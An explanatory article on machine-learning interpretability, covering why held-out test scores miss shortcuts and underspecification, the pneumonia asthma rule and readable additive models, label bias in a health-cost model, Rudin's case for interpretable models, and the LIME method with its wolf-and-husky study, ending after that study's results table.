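# Using interpretability to check what a machine-learning model has learned

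## Why a good test score does not show what a model has learned

Machine learning builds a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of having someone write the rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, may be as small as a table of points that a nurse adds up at the bedside. It may also be a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers alone what rule the model follows. Interpretability research tries to state that rule, or the part that matters for some decision, in terms a person can understand.

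Most developers start with a simpler check than interpretability. They run the model on examples not used in its training and count the right answers. This works well in many cases, and much of the case for interpretability depends on identifying exactly where the simpler check fails.

### The held-out score and its assumption

In supervised learning, the most common setting, a developer starts with inputs paired with labels, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them or patient records with what happened to the patient. The developer randomly splits this data into two parts. Training adjusts the model on one part to reduce a loss, a number measuring how far the outputs are from the labels. The model's performance on the other part, which is not used in training, is the held-out score. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split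 the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The split detects memorisation, because a model that has only stored its training examples does badly on the held-out ones.

What the score licenses is quite precise. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the held-out error of a model $f$ as the average

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big),$$

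where $D_e$ is the held-out set, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are its inputs and labels, and $\ell$ measures the error on a single example. The developer cares about the expected error, $R(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$, which is the average over an endless supply of new cases from the same source. The held-out error is a sound estimate of it if the held-out data had no influence on the model, if every example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and if there are enough examples. Nobody needs to know how the model works for any of this to hold, which is the great strength of the method.

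A held-out test score estimates a model's performance only on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Such inputs are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them in some systematic way are called out-of-distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the held-out test as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution.

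Even when test inputs are representative of those the model will meet in use, a good test score is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model passes $n$ independent trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate were $p$, a clean run would have probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ clean trials, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. So 3,000 clean trials put the limit at one in 1,000, and a model at that limit would fail about a thousand times in a million uses.

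That limit also holds only for the mix of inputs in the trials. If 1% of the 3,000 test photographs show snow, the developer has thirty trials on snow without a failure, and the limit on the failure rate for snowy photographs is about one in ten. If none of them show snow, the test sets no limit on that rate.

### Three gaps between the score and the task

One reason a good test score can mislead is that the labels may not capture everything users need from the model. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law together, although nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function to optimise. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients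 will stick to the treatment. Such a system could get a perfect held-out score and still give poor advice, even to patients from the population it was trained on.

A good test score can also mislead when the test data differ from the conditions of use. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. In use, the network would help make that judgement, before any ink was drawn. Sometimes the model itself causes the difference, because people change their behaviour to get a better result. Lipton points out that people can raise their credit scores by asking for larger credit lines while spending as before, which does not make them more able to repay.

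Even when the labels are right and the score is high, several different rules may fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out score. A procedure that selects models only by that score will return an arbitrary one of them.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the standard textbook model, early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. Growth is 0.1 per day both when $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$, so the two curves coincide for the first weeks and no score computed on those weeks can distinguish them. Yet at the peak, the ten-day infection has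 about 15% of the population ill at once, and the two-day infection about 1.5%.

Neural networks behave similarly, though the evidence is more mixed than in the epidemic example. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. All fifty copies share most of this fall, so underspecification explains the differences between them but not the fall itself. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings, the standard deviation only doubled,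 to 0.2 points. But changing the seed produces only a small part of the possible models, so these figures are a conservative measure of how much models with similar test scores can differ.

A language experiment from the same work shows more directly that the copies had learned different things. The researchers fine-tuned a hundred copies of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. Every copy's ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each copy rated sentences about a profession as more similar to sentences about a woman or a man, and by how much, and compared this with the share of women in that profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. Some copies had relied on gender much more than others, and it was impossible to tell which from their held-out scores.

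The ambiguity may be smaller in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger language models trained from different seeds drift apart and then slowly converge again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. However, agreement was less reliable for infrequent words, and rare inputs are where a user would most want it. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds seed-to-seed variation to the calculation of how much evidence is needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

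D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the problem with the surgical ink. The ink may carry information that the doctor had but the photograph lacks. If so, the rule with the best possible held-out score has to use the ink, and every well-trained copy of the model will share the defect. In an underspecified problem, a good rule is among those with the top scores, but the developer has no way to identify it.

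### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a model to tell cows from camels in photographs, and training could produce either of two rules. One uses the animal and is right 97% of the time, both in the test set and in use. The other uses the background, with grass meaning cow and sand meaning camel. It is right 98% of the time in the test set, where nearly every cow stands on grass, but 60% of the time in use, where people photograph cows on beaches and camels in zoos.

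| Right answers per 1,000 photographs | Animal rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|
| In the test set | 970 | 980 |
| In use | 970 | 600 |

Choosing by test score picks the background rule. The developer gains ten photographs per thousand on paper and loses 370 in practice.

A bigger test set from the same source makes the wrong rule more likely to score higher than the right one. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, they disagree on about 49 of every 1,000 test photographs. The wrong rule's lead of ten photographs is then about 1.4 standard errors, so it would score higher on roughly nine test sets in ten. With 10,000 photographs, its lead grows to 4.5 standard errors and it scores higher almost every time.

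Including a few photographs from the conditions of use would help far more. If they made up a fraction $q$ of the test set, the background rule's expected score would be $98 - 38q$ per cent, which drops below 97 once $q$ passes 1/38, or about 27 photographs in a thousand. Someone who knew which 27 photographs were needed could easily take them, but nobody can tell from the score which ones are needed.

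The test score in this example favours the wrong rule, so the example is closer to the surgical ink case than to underspecification. If the animal rule also scored 98%, the two rules would tie and the problem would be underspecified. The developer could not then use the score to choose between a model that works and one that does not.

### Shortcuts

The background rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that predicts the label in the available data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped a range of failures under that name and gave a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance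 when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location. Rules based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have fitted the training pictures just as well, since the moons were also smaller, so held-out pictures with the same layout could not show which of the three rules the network had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues say that which of those rules counts as the intended one depends on what people want from the model. Grass is good evidence of a cow if every photograph will come from the same farm. The model's design also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it would not have taken the location shortcut.

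Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used real photographs to build a dataset similar to the cow-and-camel case. They pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto water and land backgrounds so that bird and background usually matched. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. On held-out pictures, a standard network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. Training the same kind of network with a stronger penalty on large weights lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points but lowered accuracy on the worst combination to 21.3%, so the average was a poor guide to the worst case.

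Sagawa and colleagues largely repaired the model by training it to do well on the worst group instead of on average, and by using the stronger penalty. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy stayed at 96.6%. But the method requires every training picture to be labelled with its background, so someone must already have thought that the background might matter.

Shortcuts have not gone away with larger models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the benchmark's held-out questions, it beat the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The test met the standards of the held-out method, since its questions were new to the model and came from the same source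 as the training questions, but the model had learned nothing about reading X-rays.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a panel of open models averaged 62.63% on medical image questions with everything supplied and 53.96% with the image removed. They note that this does not prove that models ignore the images when they have them. To test whether a particular cue mattered, the researchers edited it. In 306 questions where the right answer was conspicuously longer or more specific than the wrong ones, evening out the options lowered the models' scores by 6.58 points. That is much better evidence of a shortcut than the original score alone, but the researchers could get it only because they already suspected answer length.

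### The case for looking at the model itself

By 2013, engineers in safety-related automation and control were arguing that a learned model must be correct for every possible input, not just the data at hand, so someone has to understand how it will extrapolate. One of their remedies was to build the model from submodels that each use only a few variables, so that an expert could verify each one completely.

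Lipton reviewed the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretability and found that the demand arises when the formal objective, performance on a test set, does not capture what matters in deployment. A test score is computed from only predictions and labels, so if people also want an interpretation, the predictions and labels must be leaving out something they care about. One of his examples was a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more aggressively.

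Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that interpretability is needed when a problem has not been fully specified. They distinguished this from uncertainty. A small sample or a poor sensor adds error that statisticians can quantify, whereas a missing part of the problem statement adds a bias of unknown size. Engineers cannot list and test every situation in which a semi-autonomous car might fail, but if they can see the system's reasons, they can judge whether those reasons are sound. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought a system can do without explanation if its mistakes do little harm or if long use has shown it to be reliable, as with sorting letters by postal code.

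Lipton himself complained that the word "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. He also observed that if trusting a model only means being confident that it will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model needs no interpreting. D'Amour and colleagues instead recommend writing down what the model must do and running stress tests on inputs designed to check it. For example, a developer who already suspects that a model relies on the background to recognize cows can test it on a photograph of a cow on a beach, without looking inside the model. Interpretability may help most when the developer has not yet thought of the background as a possible problem.

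Interpretability can therefore serve three purposes. The broadest is to find out what a model has learned, so that someone who knows the real-world task can compare the two. The second is to decide what further data or checks the model needs, such as the 27 photographs above. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that studying a model on ordinary inputs could help developers build sets of hard cases before the model fails, provided that claims about how it works are falsifiable and hold up when repeated. The third is to learn why the model made a particular decision, such as rejecting a loan application. Practitioners interviewed for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) counted finding and fixing a model's problems among their most important activities, and many also said they needed interpretability to comply with the law.

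### The families of methods

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its learned relationships directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) surveys the main kinds, including decision trees, scoring systems and additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input. If many models get the same score on held-out data, one of them may well be interpretable.

The other families produce post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method to explain a model that is already trained. An attribution map scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, often as a heat map laid over an image. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. A sparse autoencoder represents those activations using a few features from a large learned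 dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. Causal interventions measure the effect of a change. A counterfactual test changes one thing in the input, while an ablation disables or neutralises a part inside the model. Counterfactual tests need only black-box access, meaning access to inputs and outputs. Probes, sparse autoencoders and ablations are white-box methods, which need the model's weights or activations.

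A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe a model even when the model predicts accurately. Singh (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, therefore distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output, and a plausible explanation may not be faithful. Interpretability methods that learn from data can also fail to generalize, which is one of the problems they are meant to expose. Lee and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found in chat-formatted text but failed to carry over when researchers gave the same model ordinary web text.

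## Comparing a readable model with the task: the pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The models predicted each patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals expose people to infection. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why the project rejected its most accurate models, then reanalyse some of its data with a newer kind of readable model.

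### The asthma rule

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that weights each input and adds up the results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients.

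The reason came from another method in the comparison, which learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would be in danger at home. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

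The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients or without the asthma input, but they worried that they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues suggest that a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, because pregnant women with pneumonia may also get more aggressive care. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it.

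More testing on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem. Those patients had received the same care as the ones in the training data, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk predicted their deaths more accurately.

### Reading and editing an additive model

Logistic regression is readable but crude, because it can only draw a straight line for each input. It cannot represent the fact that a very low and a very high body temperature are both dangerous. Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M, which has the form

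$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, and $g$ converts the probability $p$ of death into log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the baseline risk. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ is a surface for two inputs, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces. The training procedure builds the curves from many small decision trees and then looks for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error.

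A reader can plot each curve as a graph of contribution to risk against the input's value, and each surface as a heat map. Together with the baseline, these plots are the whole model, so a reader does not need a post-hoc explanation that might be unfaithful. To see why one patient has a high score, the reader looks up that patient's values in the plots and sorts the contributions by size.

The pneumonia dataset had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 inputs per patient. The researchers trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The readable model, a GA2M, had 56 terms, one for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. In the 1990s, neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the readable model seems to have lost little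 or no predictive performance.

The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Caruana and colleagues propose either setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions up or down overall.

The size of the asthma effect shows roughly how much such an edit changes the predicted risk. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to pneumonia records from 1989 and found that a history of asthma reduced the odds of death by 20%, a contribution of $\ln 0.8 \approx -0.22$ to the log-odds. For a patient with asthma whose baseline risk is 10.86% and whose other terms cancel out, the model's estimate is about 8.9%. Setting the asthma term to zero returns the estimate to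 10.86%, and flipping the term's sign raises it to 13.2%.

In the lecture slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends training with suspect inputs such as asthma and editing their terms afterwards, rather than leaving those inputs out from the start. The inputs are correlated, so removing one changes the curves for the others. For example, the pneumonia data also record wheezing. Without an asthma term, the wheezing curve could absorb part of the same effect, and a reader would be less likely to notice it there.

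### Other odd terms

Once Caruana and colleagues could see all the terms, they found more that looked wrong. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, and researchers in the 1990s project had noticed neither effect. Caruana's team suspected that, as with asthma, the cause was earlier and more aggressive care. In the analysis by Lengerich and colleagues, chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30%, a larger effect than asthma's, and chronic lung disease reduced them by 18%.

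Some oddities in the model came from how hospitals recorded the data. The records use zero for a measurement that nobody took or that staff assumed was normal. Most patients have a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and the model treats that zero as a sign of low risk, probably because doctors do not order the test for patients who look healthy. For heart rate, 91% of patients have a zero, and nobody has a recorded value between 40 and 120. The heart-rate curve is flat across that range because there was no data there. If another hospital entered normal heart rates as measured, most of its patients would fall in the range where the model had learned nothing. A test set from the original hospitals could not reveal this problem because it would have the same gap.

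The age curve is flat up to 50 and climbs steeply from the late sixties, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues think the first jump may be a real effect of retirement, which changes people's insurance and how readily they see a doctor. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of sparse data at those ages. The predicted risk drops above 100, probably because the model overfits to a handful of very old patients. *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) includes "Age 105 is safer than Age 95" in its list of things the model learned.

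Caruana warns in later slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human behaviour or policy, because there is no biological reason for risk to change suddenly there. Lengerich and colleagues turned that observation into a statistical test and applied it to three decades of intensive-care records from one hospital system. In the oldest records, the risk of death jumped at ages 50, 55 and 60. Those jumps faded over time, but one at age 80 remained in the newest data.

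### The same model for an insurer and for a hospital

Caruana argues that whether a model is correct depends on how people will use it. The unedited pneumonia model is a good one for a health insurer, but a hospital would have to repair it before using it for admissions. The reason is easiest to see by separating the risk the model estimates into its parts. If $x$ describes a patient and $t$ is the treatment the patient receives, then

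$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, P(\text{death} \mid x, t).$$

The model is trained to estimate the left-hand side, which averages over the treatments that hospitals gave. An admission decision depends on one part of the right-hand side, the risk of death if the patient goes home.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if kept at home, 6% would die if treated in intensive care, and 95% go to intensive care. Their observed death rate is $0.95 \times 6 + 0.05 \times 20 = 6.7$ per cent. If 11% of other patients die, asthmatics appear to be at lower risk. An insurer forecasting next year's claims needs the 6.7% figure, but a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic needs the 20% figure. A model that predicted 20% for asthmatics would score worse on held-out data.

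Even the insurer's figure is accurate only while hospitals keep treating asthmatics as they do now. If a hospital used the unedited model to decide admissions, more asthmatics would stay at home and their death rate would rise towards 20%.

A reader who finds that asthma lowers the predicted risk has learned something about the model, but can call it an error only after deciding what the model is for.

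### What reading the model cannot supply

The pneumonia model has no input for the treatment patients received after arriving. A reader can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but needs to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to work out why. Caruana and colleagues caution that their graphs explain the model's predictions accurately but still reflect correlations, and that an odd feature in a graph could come from overfitting, an unmeasured variable or a real cause.

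Treatment records can help decide between these explanations. In the intensive-care data, Lengerich and colleagues found that the risk of death rises with blood sodium and then falls above 150 milliequivalents per litre, although such high levels are more dangerous. At about the same level, doctors start giving more water and electrolytes. Severe kidney dysfunction shows a similar pattern, with risk falling where doctors use continuous dialysis more. These matches make the treatment explanation much more believable, but finding them required data from outside the model.

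Intensive care, the familiar explanation of the asthma rule, may not fully explain it. Caruana adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a cohort study of people with severe sepsis, found that 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. All of these patients were already critically ill, so differences in admission to intensive care cannot easily explain the gap. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pooled Spanish studies of COVID-19, found 22% lower odds of death among asthmatics, and 27% lower odds among hospital patients alone. However, neither result concerns ordinary pneumonia, and asthmatics may differ from other patients in many ways.

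The model also doesn't show what the corrected asthma term should be. Setting it to zero treats asthmatics like everyone else, which still makes their estimated risk too low if they are in more danger at home. The data contain little about asthmatics who went without treatment, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. The new value has to come from a clinician's judgement or other evidence.

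The graphs depend partly on convention. When a model has both a curve for age and a surface for age and cancer, some of the age effect can move from one to the other without changing any prediction. Caruana notes that the training procedure is designed to keep as much as possible in the single-input curves, which makes them easier to read, but another procedure could produce different graphs for the same model.

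Size is a more ordinary obstacle. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 inputs and nearly 196,000 patients. Its AUC of 0.783 almost equalled that of boosted trees. But the model had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients rather than trying to examine every term. A problem like the asthma rule could easily be among the terms that nobody examines.

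### A fault in the label

The pneumonia models at least predicted the outcome that doctors cared about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that predicted patients' costs instead of their health needs. American health systems used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health needs. The model used insurance claims to predict each patient's cost in the following year, and the health systems took high predicted cost as a sign of high need.

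The researchers compared the model's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally sick at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

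The model was nearly fair as a predictor of cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their need.

Reading the model would probably not have exposed this. The developers had left race out, so the model had no race term. In a readable version, a reviewer would probably have seen that expensive past treatment and serious diagnoses raise the score, as expected in a model meant to find sick people. A careful reviewer might have asked why past spending counted for so much, but the graphs could not have shown how the link between spending and illness differs by race. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they knew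 what the label was and could compare the scores with a separate measure of health.

They also tested a different label by training new models in the same way, again without race, to predict either total cost or the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% with the cost label and 26.7% with the chronic-conditions label. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined cost with health reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

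In both cases, the care people got differed from the care they needed. Asthmatics got more care than other patients, which made them look healthier than they would have been at home. Black patients looked healthier than they were because they got less care. In the pneumonia model, the distortion appeared as a single strange term that any doctor could question, but in the cost model it was spread across every term that helped predict spending, and each of those terms could look reasonable.

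### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She objects to such explanations partly because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it, while one that matches only 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of cases, and a user cannot tell which ones.

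An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while describing the wrong process. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might instead depend nonlinearly on age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race.

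She also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least for structured data (tables whose columns already have a clear meaning). Her main example is a list of three rules that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake.

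CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f \text{ misclassifies example } i\right] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f),$$

where $\text{size}(f)$ is the number of rules. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the training examples to earn its place. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, and Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more effort and expertise to build.

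She expects underspecified problems to have accurate interpretable models, because the set of models with similar scores, which she calls the Rashomon set, probably includes one simple enough to read. She presents this as likely but does not prove it. A readable model can still learn the wrong rule, as the pneumonia rule list did.

The COMPAS comparison provides little evidence about how simple models compare with complex learned ones. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret tool had no advantage over a simple public one, which is a good argument against secrecy in courts. Her experience with New York's electrical grid is more relevant. Different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the results helped her team correct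 the data, which improved predictions more than any change of algorithm did.

Rudin discusses a rule that would forbid using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### How far the accuracy claim holds

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, provided that the readable model is a good one. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine, a modern version of the additive model, with nine alternatives. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for the boosted-tree method CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large neural network pretrained for tabular data. It took a tenth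 of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes.

The choice of readable model can greatly affect performance. On one of the seven tabular datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.224 and a decision tree 0.448, while XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, scored 0.638. The paper's new model, a neural network combined with a sparse autoencoder, scored 0.634. XGBoost still beat it on six of the seven datasets, once by more than six points. The paper classes the new model as fully interpretable, but it is less readable than a graph of risk against age, because it computes with learned features and a reader has to trust a description of what each one means.

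A developer also cannot easily know in advance which readable method to try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Additive models and learned formulas were usually best for predicting quantities. For classification, which includes tasks like the pneumonia one, the methods had no stable ranking, and a dataset's properties did little to predict which method would perform best.

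None of these comparisons covers images or language. In those areas, critics of Rudin usually reply that no readable model comes close to the accuracy of a large neural network. An additive model works for pneumonia because its inputs, such as age and heart rate, already mean something to a doctor. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a model with a separate curve for each pixel would be neither accurate nor informative.

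Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage on images, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into the networks. Her example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. A user can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so the user cannot tell from the matched pictures whether two heads count as similar because of their markings or because of the light.

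## Finding shortcuts in models that cannot be read directly

Most image and text classifiers have neither readable curves nor built-in comparisons with training examples. To find out what such a model relies on, people usually start with an attribution map for a single prediction. Some methods create the map by changing the input many times and recording the model's outputs, while others trace the output back through the network's weights and activations.

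### Making a map from queries alone

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works with any classifier because it uses only the model's outputs. LIME first divides the input into parts a person can recognise, which are words in a text and patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph. It then makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random set of words deleted or patches greyed out, and runs the model on every copy. It fits a linear model to the results that predicts the classifier's output from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original.

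Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the input and $g$ a candidate explanation. LIME looks for the $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\Omega(g) + \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[g(z') - f(z)\big]^2.$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros showing which parts of the original remain in the copy. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the copy and the original grows. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity, in practice by limiting the explanation to $K$ parts.

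In an invented example, a classifier gives a message a 90% probability of being about atheism. Copies of the message without the word "Posting" get about 50%, and copies without "God" get about 88%. The fitted weights will be near 0.4 for "Posting" and 0.02 for "God", which shows that the classifier depends on a word unrelated to religion.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a shortcut in a classifier trained to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier scored 94.0% on held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

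The researchers built a test from 1,638 web pages on the two subjects. The classifier got 57.3% right, compared with 50% for guessing. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, got 69.0% of the web pages right. It scored lower than the first on the held-out messages, at 88.6%, so a developer choosing by held-out score would have picked the worse classifier. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier after seeing explanations of a few messages from each. They did better when an algorithm chose messages whose explanations together covered the most important words than when the messages were chosen at random.

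LIME's explanations can also be wrong. It cannot explain a classifier that labels sepia photographs as "retro", because removing patches leaves the remaining ones sepia. Its linear fit can be poor if the classifier is far from linear even near the original input. And because the altered copies are random, a second run may give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this problem. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words per review, it recovered more than 90% of those words, but these classifiers were far simpler than the image networks on which people also use LIME.

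### The wolf and husky study

In the best-known experiment in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty wolf-or-husky classifier to see whether people would notice the fault. They chose twenty training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled sixty further photographs "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

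The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and in the other two the classifier labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions.

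| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

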